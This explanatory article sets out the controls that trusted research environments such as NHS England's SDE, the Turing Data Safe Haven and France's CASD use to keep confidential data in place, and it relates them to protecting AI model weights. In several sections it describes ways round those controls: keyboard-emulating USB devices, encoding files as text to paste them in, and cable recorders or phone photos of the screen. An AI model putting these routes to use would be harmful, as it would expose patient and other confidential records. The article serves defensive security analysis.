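# Technical controls in remote desktop access to confidential research data, and their use for AI model weights

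## How a remote desktop keeps confidential data in place

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing service in which approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away. Statistical offices, universities and health services run TREs for records such as hospital admissions, tax returns and census answers. The researcher usually works through a remote desktop. The data and the analysis software stay on the host's servers, and the researcher's computer receives a picture of the screen. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, describe this as giving the researcher a "window" onto the data, and write that since 2003 it has become the standard way worldwide to open sensitive records to research. AI companies have a related problem when outsiders need to work with model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

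### A session from login to release

NHS England, which runs England's public health service, keeps patient records for research in a TRE called the Secure Data Environment (SDE). Suppose a university researcher wants to compare hospital admissions across age groups. The university first signs an agreement with NHS England for the project, and a manager named under that agreement creates the researcher's account. The researcher then chooses a password, links an authenticator app on a phone, accepts the terms of use and passes an induction assessment.

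After that, each session starts in an ordinary web browser. The researcher enters an email address, a password and a six-digit code from the phone, which shows a new code every 60 seconds. The login portal acts as a gateway, which is a server reachable from outside that checks a user's login and passes the session to the desktop behind it. A researcher with several projects picks one, then selects "Launch the virtual desktop" and waits a few minutes.

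During the wait, the host's system prepares a virtual desktop, which runs on the host's server and is operated by the user from a separate machine. According to NHS England's *Accessing the SDE and the desktop*, the SDE is a series of virtual machines (simulated computers, each running in software on a larger physical one) in the cloud, with statistical tools such as RStudio already installed. Once ready, the desktop appears in the researcher's browser, and from then on the researcher's laptop does little more than show images and pass on keystrokes.

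Streaming products differ in detail, but Amazon DCV illustrates fairly clearly how the images travel. According to Amazon Web Services' *What Is Amazon DCV?*, software on the server compresses the application's visual output and sends it as an encrypted stream of pixels, which a client program on the user's machine decrypts and displays. Input travels in the other direction. When a researcher types a command to count admissions by age, each keypress goes to the server, where the statistical software runs the count. The records stay on the server, and the researcher receives a new image showing the result.

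Researchers can keep files in four places inside the SDE: a home folder, a shared storage drive, GitLab (which stores code and its earlier versions) and Databricks (one of the analysis tools). When the session closes, the system destroys files saved anywhere else.

Suppose the researcher now wants to use the finished table in a paper. The only permitted way to take it out is to request its release, on the terms set out in NHS England's *Output your results*. The table must contain only summary results. The researcher has to replace any count under 10 with a zero or an asterisk and round larger counts to the nearest 5, so that 7 patients become "*" and 43 become 45. The researcher submits the file with a written description of the work and its data sources. Staff review the request within three working days, and if they approve it, the researcher downloads the table from a link in an email.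 This review is called output checking, and many hosts call the checkpoint an airlock. Egress is the general term for data leaving a secure environment by any route, official or unofficial.

### The channels inside the connection

A remote desktop can carry much more than a picture. The best-documented case is Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP). Microsoft's *1.3.2 RDP Channels and Multitransport Connections* assigns the graphics and the user's input to the main connection. Everything else runs in additional "virtual channels". During setup, the user's machine requests a list of these channels and the server confirms it, up to a limit of 31 according to Microsoft's *1.3.3 Static Virtual Channels*. One of these channels can carry a further set of channels.

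Microsoft's catalogue includes separate extensions for the clipboard, the file system, printing, serial ports, smart cards, sound and USB devices. With drive redirection on, the laptop's own disk appears inside the remote session, and the user can drag files onto it. With the clipboard on, the user can copy and paste text and graphics between local and remote programs. These extensions are convenient for an office worker connecting from home, but on a server that holds patient records, each is a way for data to leave unchecked.

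"Pixel-only" streaming therefore describes a configuration more than a technology. The host sends the screen image, accepts keyboard and mouse input, and turns other features off. In Amazon DCV, an administrator sets these permissions in a file. Amazon Web Services' *Adding permissions* lists display, keyboard, mouse, clipboard-copy, clipboard-paste, file-download, file-upload, printer and usb as separate features, each of which the administrator can allow or deny for a given user or group. A permission can allow more than its name suggests. The printer permission, for instance, lets a user create PDF files from the server on the local machine, so a host that blocks downloads but allows printing still lets users save confidential data locally.

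The term is also slightly imprecise for RDP. Under Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol*, the server sends rendering data that the user's machine turns into drawing commands, whereas DCV sends finished images. This difference matters less for keeping files in place than which channels are open.

### Four threats

An outside attacker, who has no approval and no working login, may try to guess passwords, look for a flaw in the gateway's software, or plant a program that records keystrokes on a researcher's laptop.

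Someone using another person's account poses a different problem, because the login works. They may have borrowed the login from a colleague or stolen it. An outside attacker with a working login poses the same problem, because the session appears legitimate and there is little basis for the server to refuse it. NHS England's user agreement forbids both logging in with another user's details and letting an unauthorised person use one's own.

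Careless approved users are probably the most common of the four, though the evidence is thin. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 TRE operators under a nondisclosure agreement. None reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities, but two acknowledged lapses such as a researcher asking to export data that the rules did not permit. The lack of reported breaches proves little, because most of the 73 operators they approached did not take part, and those who did could not report a theft that nobody had noticed. NHS England gives an example of a careless mistake in *Safe outputs*, in which a researcher submits program code for release that contains enough information to identify someone. One line selects patients by age, sex, ethnicity, heart disease and small local area, and a comment beside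 it gives the number of matches as three.

A dishonest approved user is allowed into the session but intends to take data away or look up a particular person. Some of the operators Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed worried about screen capture, which they thought was difficult to detect. A researcher could also compare a record on the remote screen with information on a second screen connected to the internet. This looks harder to detect than Ritchie and Smith suggest. They call detection "straightforward" because genuine research has a distinctive pattern and every remote facility records activity. But a log cannot show what is on the second screen, and the gaps operators described to Kavianpour and colleagues included an audit trail too poor to show what researchers had done. Many of the TREs in that sample had little or no automated auditing.

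### Six controls and what they are for

The most basic control is the virtual desktop, which keeps the data off the researcher's machine so that the dataset isn't lost if the laptop is lost or infected. The servers and software behind it are called virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), and Kavianpour and colleagues found that TREs generally take this form. Most of the operators gave each user a separate virtual machine. A few put several users on one shared system, which uses the hardware better but isolates projects less. A virtual desktop also needs a closed network, because a researcher with an open web browser inside the session could attach a dataset to an email without using the clipboard. SATRE, a British specification for TREs, therefore requires them to block outbound internet connections by default.

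Pixel-only streaming is meant to send the user's machine only what a person could see on the screen, but the user may still be able to copy what is displayed. Amazon DCV can withhold permission for screenshots, in which case a capture tool on Windows or macOS records a black image. One operator in the interviews used monitoring software to detect people running screenshot tools on their laptops. Neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone, and how much they could take that way depends on how much data the screen can show and how quickly.

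Clipboard and file redirection are optional channels that let text or files pass between the remote and local machines. Any pixel-only configuration blocks both, but hosts often relax the block in one direction. SATRE requires hosts to stop users copying data out through the clipboard, but allows text to come in. Genes & Health's *How to get your data in* permits pastes of up to 10 kilobytes into that health study's TRE and none out of it. The SDE lets researchers paste in small pieces of code, but NHS England's *Copy and pasting code into SDE* warns that anything above 1 kilobyte, about 1,000 characters, triggers an alert, after which staff ask what the material was. Letting text in carries a risk because a user who could bring in a list of names and birth dates might match it against records that carry no names.

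Hosts cannot fully close the inward route. Kavianpour and colleagues note that an operator can disable the paste shortcut, but that a knowledgeable user can get around this with a single command on the local machine. The keyboard channel has to stay open for anyone to work, and a program can send keystrokes through it as easily as a person can.

An IP allowlist accepts connections only from listed network addresses, for example those of one university. It is meant to block strangers who try to log in from elsewhere. SATRE lists it as optional, on the grounds that it helps to avoid "speculative attacks". Some operators accept any address in particular countries, which is a coarser version of the same control. Because an address identifies a network, the allowlist accepts connections from anyone on a listed network.

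A managed device is a computer that an organisation configures and updates, and on which the user has no administrator rights. These restrictions are meant to keep keystroke recorders and capture tools off the researcher's machine. If the gateway also checks which device is connecting, a thief cannot use a stolen password from their own laptop. Hosts' device requirements vary widely. The strictest arrangement in the interviews required researchers to use a managed device in one specific room on campus. UC Santa Barbara's *Secure Compute Research Environment User Guide* calls only for "trusted devices", which the researcher controls and keeps patched, and strongly discourages using airport kiosks and friends' computers. NHS England makes users responsible for configuring their devices and running virus protection on them.

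Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a phone prompt, a code or a hardware key. It exists because people reuse passwords, choose weak ones and type them into fake websites. SATRE requires it for all users. MFA protects against stolen passwords but much less against lent ones, since a person willing to hand over a password can read out the code as well. Users also normally pass the check once per session, because after login the server issues a session token, a digital pass that saves them from logging in again for each request.

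Few hosts apply all six controls at full strength to all their data. In the Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven, for example, the sensitivity of the data determines whether users may copy and paste. The table gives the purpose of each control against each threat, with a dash where the control has no particular purpose.

| Control | Outside attacker | Person using another's account | Careless approved user | Dishonest approved user |
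|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual desktop | Keeps data files off laptops that an attacker might steal or infect | Keeps the work on a machine that the host can monitor and shut down | Leaves no local copy to lose or forward | Keeps the work on a machine that the host can monitor and shut down |
| Pixel-only streaming | Exposes images, and no files, to malicious software on the laptop | Limits what leaves to what the screen shows | Prevents saving a file locally by mistake | Limits what leaves to what the screen shows |
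| Blocked clipboard and file transfer | Denies malicious software on the laptop a route to the files | Closes the quick routes for bulk copying | Prevents pasting records into an email or local document | Closes the quick routes for bulk copying |
| IP allowlist | Refuses connections from unlisted networks | Refuses the login if it comes from an unlisted network | Prevents work from unlisted networks, such as a café's | – |
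| Managed device | Reduces the chance of malicious software on the laptop | Refuses the login from an unknown machine, if the gateway checks | Takes updates and security settings out of the user's hands | Prevents the user from installing capture tools |
| MFA | Makes a guessed password insufficient | Makes a stolen password insufficient | – | – |

The last column shows the least protection. An approved user can log in legitimately, and none of the six controls prevents them from reading a number off the screen and writing it down. SATRE requires hosts to prevent unauthorised egress only "to a reasonable extent", and its guidance names photographs of the screen as difficult to control. NHS England therefore has rules against what it cannot block technically, including screenshots, screen sharing and transcription by hand. Penalties include loss of access.

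Rules, training and output checks belong to a wider scheme called the Five Safes, which the Office for National Statistics developed, according to Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020). Its five parts are safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The six technical controls come under "safe settings", and King's College London's *CREATE Trusted Research Environment Security Model* (2024) likewise places network security and MFA there.

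### Model weights

A current AI model is a very long calculation. Its weights, which Kavianpour and colleagues call "a set of numbers", are the values used in that calculation, and the developer sets them by training. Weights already pose an egress problem for TRE operators, because a model trained on patient records can contain traces of those records, or data that someone has deliberately hidden in it. Eight of the 22 operators prohibited the export of AI models and five allowed it. For an AI company, the weights themselves are the secret. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware, outside the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or hidden faults, can do a good deal by sending prompts and reading the answers, but some tests require either the weights or tools that operate on them directly.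 These tests include retraining the model to find out what it can do when it no longer refuses, and examining the intermediate values in the calculation while it produces an answer.

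## The Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven: controls set by sensitivity

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, publishes almost everything about its TRE, the Data Safe Haven, including the code, the settings, the tests that administrators run and the reasons behind the design. This is probably the fullest public specification of the controls around a remote research desktop. According to SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*, anyone can use the code to set up a TRE on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Institute uses the Data Safe Haven for work with outside partners and for hackathons on sensitive data. In *The Turing Data Safe Haven*, the project's home page, the Institute declines to guarantee that any copy is secure, because security depends heavily on how each organisation deploys the code and handles its data.

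The software builds a separate, closed environment for each project. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Deploy a Secure Research Environment*, an administrator first fills in a configuration file. The file lists the network addresses users may connect from and has separate switches for copying text out and pasting text in. Because each project has its own file, a host can set strict controls for one project and loose ones for another without running two different systems.

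### Five tiers

*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sets out the scheme for deciding how strict the controls should be. The scheme assigns a tier to each phase of work, called a work package, rather than to a dataset, because harmless inputs can produce sensitive results. A work package includes the data, the planned analysis and the expected results. The paper's example is a project that takes public social media posts and produces a list of people who may have an undiagnosed neurological condition.

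Tier 0 is for public information. Tier 1 is for material that the team plans to publish eventually and keeps private mainly to stay ahead of competitors. Tier 2 covers confidential information whose disclosure would do little damage. It also covers pseudonymised records, which have codes in place of names, if the people classifying them are strongly confident that nobody could identify the individuals. If their confidence is weak, the records belong in Tier 3, along with most other personal data and sensitive commercial information. Tier 4 is for personal data whose disclosure would seriously threaten someone's safety, health or security, and for material that a state or a serious criminal group might try to steal.

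The expected threats also change with the tier. At Tier 2, Arenas and colleagues worry mostly about well-meaning researchers who get around the rules, and about data that everyone wrongly believes to be anonymous. At Tier 3 they add outsiders with limited resources, such as activists, investigative journalists, competent lone hackers and most criminals. They plan for states, and for hostile people who join the project team, only at Tier 4. Their design for that tier is a locked room where the computers are fixed to the desks and nobody may bring a phone.

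The Data Safe Haven does not support Tier 4. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers* says that the Institute has never worked on a project at that level and has given only limited thought to the controls it would need. An AI company that wanted to protect model weights from a state would therefore have no ready-made Data Safe Haven configuration to use.

For anything likely to be Tier 2 or above, three people work through a flowchart separately: the lead researcher, a representative of the data provider and an independent referee. If they can't agree and the project goes ahead, the highest tier any of them proposed applies. Until the tier is settled, the data sit in a Tier 3 environment, so a mistake at this stage usually means too much protection. Arenas and colleagues added the referee to offset the other two's incentives, since data providers are little affected by overly strict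 controls and researchers bear less of the risk from loose ones.

### What each tier allows

At every tier, researchers log in with a password and MFA and work on a desktop in their browser. The table shows the controls that vary by tier, and combines the Institute's current tier page with its older, more detailed *Built-in technical controls*. Tiers 0 and 1 share a column because their technical controls are the same. The Institute rarely uses the Data Safe Haven for these two tiers and prefers ordinary work devices and cloud services.

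| Control | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed addresses | Any | Networks that the Institute or a partner organisation manages | Restricted networks that only known researchers can use |
| User device | Researcher's own | Researcher's own | Managed device with antivirus software and regular updates |
| Physical space | Anywhere | Anywhere, provided the connection comes through an approved network | Medium-security space, with controlled entry and shielded screens where needed |
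| Clipboard | Open in both directions | Blocked in both directions | Blocked in both directions |
| File transfer to or from the user's device | Blocked for researchers, although the desktop can reach the internet | Blocked | Blocked |

The software enforces only some of the controls in the table. At Tier 2 it adds an IP allowlist, closes off the internet and blocks copy and paste. At Tier 3 it adds only a shorter list of permitted software packages. Researchers who write in Python or R depend on add-on packages from public libraries, and can install any of them at Tier 2 but only approved ones at Tier 3. The Institute arranges the managed devices, rooms and restricted networks itself, and another organisation that deployed the same code would have to arrange its own. Although the software changes little between Tier 2 and Tier 3, Arenas and colleagues call this step the most significant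 in the model, for both productivity and risk.

At Tier 3, the Institute uses the network address to enforce its controls on devices and rooms. A firewall can check where a connection comes from, but not whether the user has administrator rights on the laptop or whether someone is reading over their shoulder. The Institute therefore runs a restricted network that admits only managed devices and covers only certain rooms. The allowlist for a Tier 3 project contains only that network's addresses, so a connection from one of them indicates that the device and room are acceptable too.

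This works only if nobody gets onto the network another way, because a personal laptop connected to it would pass the firewall's check. Arenas and colleagues therefore rule out remote access to the restricted network, including through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that places a distant computer on an organisation's network. France's CASD, which serves confidential official statistics, relies less on inference and accepts connections only from a dedicated terminal that it supplies.

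An IP address check is also weaker when more people share the address. The Alan Turing Institute's *deploy a dsh secure research environment* suggests allowing administrators to connect from the address of the Institute's "VPN and/or the Turing Guest network". If guests do share that address, a visitor on the office Wi-Fi would pass the check but would still need an administrator's login.

The documentation is slightly inconsistent about rooms. Under the older page, a researcher's home can count as a medium-security space if the researcher takes enough care to keep family members from seeing the screen. This is hard to reconcile with a network available only in particular offices. The current tier page does not mention homes, and describes a medium-security space as one where card access or a guest list limits entry to known researchers.

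### What has changed

Version 5.0.0 of the documentation dates from August 2024, and the newest release that the Alan Turing Institute lists on its documentation site is 5.7.1, from February 2026. The tiers themselves have stayed much the same over that period. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of data-safe-haven*, a copy of the project's release notes, records several changes around them:

- Version 5.1.0 (November 2024) let administrators enter the word "Internet" in place of a list of user addresses, which switches the allowlist off. It also began collecting activity logs from the virtual desktops in one place.
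- Version 5.2.0 (December 2024) extended the logs to the firewall, users' home folders and the storage areas through which files enter and leave.
- Version 5.3.0 (January 2025) repaired support for Tiers 0 and 1, whose desktops had lacked the internet access they were supposed to have.
- Version 5.4.0 (March 2025) gave administrators commands for editing the list of approved packages. Upgrading could delete an existing list, and they then had to restore it by hand.
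- Version 5.5.0 (July 2025) added a notice to users about the limits of clipboard control.

For 5.7.1, the Alan Turing Institute's *Release Highlights* lists easier upgrades and adjustable disk sizes, and nothing that affects the tiers.

The logging is the most useful security addition, since many of the TREs that Kavianpour and colleagues surveyed had little automated auditing. The "Internet" setting suits Tiers 0 and 1, but that single word in a stricter project's configuration file can remove an important control. The file has a similar switch for internet access from inside the environment, with a warning in capitals that turning it on lets data leave without oversight or approval.

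The bigger changes have come since 2019. Arenas and colleagues recommended forbidding Tier 2 users to copy data out, but leaving the clipboard working and relying on users to accept the rule when they signed up. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the Institute's own system as already blocking such copying, so practice may have been ahead of the recommendation. They also allowed Tier 0 and 1 users to connect by secure shell (SSH), a text-only connection that makes copying files very easy. The current system blocks the Tier 2 clipboard and requires the browser desktop at all tiers. The Institute has moved towards technical enforcement even for less sensitive data.

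### Testing a control by trying to break it

The Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* describes how an administrator can confirm that an environment at Tier 2 or above behaves as intended. In most of the tests, the administrator attempts something forbidden.

The best example is the test of the rule that researchers may use Tier 3 only from a secure room. The administrator first tries to log in from home with a managed laptop, the right password and the correct VPN connection, and this attempt must fail. The administrator then tries from the research office with the same kind of device and credentials, and this attempt must succeed. Since only the location has changed, the two results show that the system responds to location. If the administrator tried only from home, a failure might mean that the server was down. Afterwards, the administrator compares the firewall's list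 of addresses with those of the research rooms. Where there is a high risk of people seeing each other's screens, the administrator also visits to check that partitions or screen filters are in place.

The administrator also tests the clipboard by copying text on the laptop and trying to paste it into the remote desktop, then trying the reverse. Both attempts must fail. Attempts to log in by SSH or to open a website from inside the environment must also fail. A person who has a valid account but does not belong to the project should be able to log in but find no desktop to open. At Tier 3, the administrator also tries to install a package that is not on the approved list.

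For some of these tests, the administrator has to save a screenshot as evidence. For others, including the test of the managed-device rule, ticking a box is enough. The administrator confirms that an IT team manages the device, that the user has no administrator rights on it, and that only managed devices can use the allowed addresses. No step requires anyone to bring a personal laptop into the research office and try to connect, although this would be easy and would test the assumption that the whole Tier 3 arrangement depends on.

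The clipboard test has a narrower gap, because it covers the ordinary paste command but not a program that types text automatically. It shows that the control stops a colleague in a hurry, but gives little evidence that it would stop a determined one. All the results describe the system only on the day of the test, and an administrator could change the address list afterwards. SATRE recommends that hosts check their configuration regularly but does not require it.

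### Why a host might relax its controls

Arenas and colleagues argue that applying the Tier 3 rules to everything would make leaks more likely. They worry about a "workaround breach", in which a well-intentioned researcher gets around a control to make work easier. Suppose a team with low-sensitivity data must use a particular room, a particular laptop and a short list of packages. Some members will conclude that the rules are pointless, and one may copy the dataset to a personal computer, where none of the controls apply. Arenas and colleagues link this to "security fatigue", which they blame on measures that are needlessly restrictive or don't work.

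Universities are especially exposed because academics have a lot of freedom in how they work and can often avoid a facility they dislike. Arenas and colleagues accept moral responsibility for breaches by researchers who chose not to use their system, even where the institution's policy required them to use it. On that view, a host has to consider the security of data that never reach its TRE as well as the data inside it.

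The argument is plausible, but Arenas and colleagues give no figures for how often workarounds happen or how much looser controls reduce them. The argument also depends on accurate classification. If a team wrongly believes its records are anonymous, personal data will end up behind weak controls. The referee and the initial stay in a Tier 3 environment are meant to catch such errors. Arenas and colleagues also recommend keeping records of how people handle even Tier 0 data, so that a host can trace what happened if it misjudged the data's sensitivity.

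The same reasoning supports some controls that a skilled person could defeat. Arenas and colleagues expect their users to be technically able, but see value in "inconvenience barriers" that make the wrong action slightly harder than the right one. Blocking the clipboard, for example, won't stop someone who is determined to take the data, but it will keep a person from pasting a few rows into an email without thinking, which is the main danger at Tier 2.

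The controls also have everyday drawbacks. The Alan Turing Institute notes that password managers cannot fill in a researcher's login for the environment. After passing the gateway, the researcher has to log in again on the remote desktop, which the laptop receives only as an image, so the password manager has no text box to fill in. The blocked clipboard also prevents the researcher from pasting the password. Having to type it encourages researchers to choose a short, memorable one. In their advice on SSH, Arenas and colleagues recommended storing passphrases in a password manager so that people would not choose weak ones to save typing, but the clipboard block removes that remedy here. MFA partly compensates for the weaker passwords.

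Tier 3 is more inconvenient for researchers. They can't work while travelling unless they visit a partner with a linked network. To use software that isn't on the approved list, they have to upload it to a holding area, wait for a review and get approval from both the lead researcher and the referee. Arenas and colleagues expected managed devices to be among the most controversial requirements, because scientists are protective of the computers they work on every day. They advise institutions to supply managed laptops with plenty of research software and a way to install packages without administrator rights.

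### SATRE and European law

SATRE treats tiers as optional. SATRE's *Data management*, from version 1.0, gives much the same reason for having them, warning that a single standard would force all projects to use the strictest settings, even projects that don't need them. Limits on physical location and IP allowlists are also optional. In those respects, the Data Safe Haven at Tier 3 goes well beyond what SATRE requires. Tiers 0 and 1 fall short of it, since they allow users to copy text out and reach the internet. This is less serious because SATRE's guidance on copying is about sensitive data, which those tiers should not contain.

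SATRE 1.0 appeared in October 2023 and version 2.0 in June 2026. Version 2.0 mainly adds 23 requirements and recommendations for TREs that work together as a federation. DARE UK, the research programme behind SATRE, says the rest of the specification was also reviewed and refined. Version 2.0 repeats the clipboard rule, which bars copying out but allows pasting in, word for word from *Computing technology and Information Security*, the relevant part of version 1.0.

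Both versions also say that hosts must take reasonable steps against unauthorised transfers into the TRE as well as out of it, and give the example of stopping users from pasting text from their own machine. SATRE thus allows inward paste under one heading and more or less recommends against it under another. A host can block inward paste as a precaution but doesn't have to do so to comply.

The European Union will require some of these controls by law for health data. Under Article 73 of the European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, the public bodies that grant access to health records for research must do so through a "secure processing environment", the regulation's term for a TRE. Only people named in the data permit may enter, each with an individual identity. The host must keep access logs for at least a year and use state-of-the-art measures to minimise the risk of unauthorised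 reading, copying, modification or removal. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. The article does not mention clipboards, network addresses or managed devices. It leaves the technical requirements to the European Commission, which has until March 2027 to set them. Most of the regulation's rules on research use apply from March 2029.

### One-way paste

CSC, Finland's national computing centre for research, offers a virtual desktop for sensitive data. Users can copy text through the clipboard from their laptop to the remote desktop, but not back. According to CSC's *Working with your Desktop*, they turn this on by pressing Ctrl, Alt and Shift together to open a panel and selecting "Text input", which they must do again each session. Only the project's manager can export files, through a separate route and only in encrypted form.

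The panel is part of Apache Guacamole, free software that displays a remote desktop in a browser. The Data Safe Haven also uses Guacamole, as does a health data service in north-west England, which disables the clipboard entirely, according to LSC SDE's *Computing Interfaces*. The difference between these hosts is therefore a matter of policy. An organisation that runs the Data Safe Haven could copy CSC's arrangement by switching on pasting in and leaving copying out switched off.

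Inward paste lets researchers bring in code they need and have written elsewhere. Retyping 200 lines by hand wastes time and introduces errors. However, allowing researchers to paste text also lets them bring in much more than a few lines of their own analysis.

Text pasted into the environment can include personal data. A name and a date of birth take up about 30 characters, so a paste of 10 kilobytes, the limit at Genes & Health, can hold those details for more than 300 people. In the Data Safe Haven's scheme, adding a dataset creates a new work package, which people have to classify again because the combined data may identify someone. Pasting in a list bypasses that step, so the environment could hold more sensitive information than its tier allows without anyone knowing.

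It also covers software. A user can convert any file into text, usually at four characters for every three bytes, and turn it back into a file on the other side. At 10 kilobytes per paste, a one-megabyte program would need about 130 pastes, which would be tedious by hand but could be done with a short script. This way, a user could bring in a package that isn't on the approved list, or code that no referee has seen. Even a well-meaning user could cause harm, since code from the internet can contain hidden faults or malicious instructions. King's College London, in *risk awareness*, tells users of its TRE to check the origin, reliability and signatures of outside code before running it, which leaves much of the burden on them.

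Malicious code does less harm in a closed network because it can't send the data to anyone outside. Arenas and colleagues rate the risk from tampered packages as low for that reason, though they still recommend guarding against it. The code would need another way to get data out, such as the screen or a file that a researcher submits for release. Pasted text is therefore most dangerous when a dishonest user already has such a route in mind and wants a tool to exploit it.

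Blocking inward paste would slow that person down rather than stop them, because they could still enter text through the keyboard. SATRE's guidance mentions a USB device that acts as a keyboard and types large amounts of text into the laptop. A host could look for typing that is too fast or too regular to be human, but a patient user could slow the device to a normal typing speed and leave it running overnight.

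## France's CASD: access only from a dedicated terminal

At Tier 3, the Alan Turing Institute requires a managed device, which can be an ordinary laptop. France's secure data access centre, the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), is stricter. Researchers can reach its data only through an SD-Box, a small terminal that CASD designed. CASD holds wage, tax, health, school and criminal records. It is a non-profit consortium, and *Le CASD* (Marquier, 2025) lists six members, including the national statistics institute INSEE, the central bank, and GENES, a group of economics and statistics schools.

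Gadouche (2019), who directs CASD, explains in *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)* why INSEE and GENES chose hardware. The earliest secure centres abroad, which date from the 1980s, were rooms that researchers had to travel to. The remote systems that followed relied on software installed on workstations that the host did not manage. Gadouche argues that this approach offered too little security and often caused compatibility problems. Compatibility is less of a problem now, since researchers need only a browser to use NHS England's SDE or the Data Safe Haven. The security argument still holds, because the browser runs on a computer that the host doesn't control.

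### The box and the card

The SD-Box contains a smart-card reader and a fingerprint reader. CASD's *New design for SD-Box* describes the fifth version, which has an aluminium case and a touch screen for settings and status messages. The researcher's institution provides a monitor, keyboard, mouse and internet connection. The box holds no research data. According to CASD's *Infrastructure*, it opens a secure link to CASD's central system, where each project has its own server and all processing takes place.

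CASD's *Guide utilisateur* (2026) describes the login. When the box displays "You may connect", the researcher inserts a personal card, enters a PIN, selects a project and places a finger on the sensor. The card also carries a security certificate, a digital credential that identifies its holder to the server. Older cards opened only one project each, but CASD's *Biometric connection* explains that the newer type gives access to all of a researcher's projects after a single fingerprint check.

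CASD takes the fingerprints in person and stores only their minutiae, the points where ridges end or divide. It keeps these encrypted on its servers, and the only key is on the researcher's card. Without the card, neither CASD's staff nor someone who stole a copy from the servers could read the fingerprint data.

A fingerprint is much harder to lend than a password or a phone code. To use a researcher's SD-Box login, a colleague would need the card, the PIN and the researcher's fingerprint, so the researcher would have to be present. However, the check takes place at login, so a researcher could log in and then let someone else use the terminal. CASD tells users to remove the card whenever they step away, even briefly. This locks the terminal until the researcher logs in again, while the session stays open on the server and calculations continue.

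Inside the session, researchers cannot reach the internet, print, or copy text out. CASD's guide also forbids them to plug anything into the box except a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, but it does not describe how the ports respond to other devices. Gadouche writes that users cannot technically retrieve files from the box, so they should not be able to take data out on a memory stick even if the port accepts it. A keyboard port is harder to restrict, because the box would recognise the automatic typing device in SATRE's guidance as a keyboard.

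### Installation and return

Before CASD sends a box, the institution that will house it signs a hosting agreement naming the site, and its IT department fills in a technical form. The box must be kept in a lockable room, with the screen visible only to the user. At the end of the project, the researcher returns the box with its power supply and destroys the card. CASD's *Price List* lists a charge of €827 for a box that is returned damaged or not returned. A stolen box contains no data and cannot be used to log in without a valid card and the cardholder's fingerprint, which limits the harm from theft even though the charge seems low as a deterrent.

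CASD has no obvious way to check remotely where a monitor faces. In a notice from around mid-2026, *Visits to SD-Box hosting sites*, CASD announced a series of inspections. Staff will check where each box stands, how the screen is positioned and whether anyone has tampered with the box. Hosts agree to such visits in their contracts. CASD wrote that it will contact "certain institutions", so many boxes may go uninspected.

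Gadouche (2025), in *Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique*, reports 1,417 boxes in operation in 2025 and 1,956 active user accounts in May of that year, or about 1.4 accounts per box. CASD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025) gives the most recent count of projects, 720 in 2024. The number of boxes doubled between 2020 and 2024, and by December 2024 institutions in 18 other countries housed 210 of them. CASD runs the service with about 40 employees.

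### What changes when the laptop goes

Researchers who open the remote desktop on an ordinary managed laptop also use that laptop to read email, open attachments and browse the web, and any of these can bring in malicious software. The restrictions on a managed device help a good deal, but many programs don't need administrator rights to run, and on Windows even these can usually capture the screen. Amazon DCV's screenshot block is meant to prevent this from the server's side.

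When the remote desktop runs in a browser tab, a browser extension with permission to read every page could record what the tab displays or the password as the researcher types it. If the extension also has permission to read cookies, it might copy the session token, which would let an attacker skip the login. Institutions can restrict extensions, but the host of the data has to trust that each institution has done so.

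The SD-Box is only a terminal, so it has no email program or general web browser, and the researcher can't add a screen recorder. An infected attachment on the researcher's own laptop doesn't affect the session, because the laptop isn't used for it. An institution could make a managed laptop nearly as limited, but the researcher would then need a second computer for everything else, as CASD's users already do.

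The box also makes CASD responsible for the device, rather than the researcher's institution. A data host that accepts managed laptops from hundreds of universities relies on hundreds of IT departments, some much better than others. CASD configures every box itself, and its servers accept logins only from authenticated boxes with current software. Gadouche therefore claims that CASD fully manages each component of the access chain. This is slightly too strong, since the monitor, keyboard and mouse belong to the institution where the box is installed. Someone could fit a recorder to the keyboard cable and collect whatever the researcher types, though a stolen PIN would be useless without the researcher's card and fingerprint.

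The main drawback of a uniform device is that a flaw in its software could affect all 1,417 boxes at once. CASD has outside firms test the system, and reports that a July 2024 audit by the security company Orange Cyberdefense confirmed a "very high level of security". The activity report does not describe what the auditors tried or found, so it is weak evidence about any particular attack. Gadouche gives no figures on how often attackers had compromised researchers' own workstations. The main argument for the box is the number of attack routes it removes, which is a good argument but doesn't show how many breaches the box has prevented.

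### What stays in the room

A dedicated terminal cannot stop a user from photographing the screen with a phone. CASD forbids this and any other attempt to capture the screen's image. The ban covers even login pages and error messages, unless CASD asks for a picture in writing. The terminal also cannot detect a colleague reading over the researcher's shoulder. The researcher's ordinary laptop, with its own camera and internet connection, may be on the same desk.

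A recorder on the monitor cable would make a cleaner copy of the screen than a phone. CASD's *New SD-Box version* describes a model with two HDMI ports, the standard sockets for monitors. A recorder connected between the box and the monitor could probably save everything the researcher displays, unless the box encrypts the signal and the recorder cannot decode it. The locked room and the inspections make this riskier for an intruder but do little to stop an approved researcher, who has the key.

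CASD and its partners instead restrict phones in shared "safe rooms". CASD runs these with two German data centres and the UK Data Service, and researchers can use them to work on one another's national data. The shared rules, which CASD reproduces, ban laptops and allow phones only for researchers who need one to log in, who must then put it in a locker. Staff watch through an open door and check any notes that leave the room, and some highly sensitive data require video recording. These rules are much stricter than those for an SD-Box in a researcher's own office, and researchers must travel to the room, which remote access was supposed to make unnecessary.

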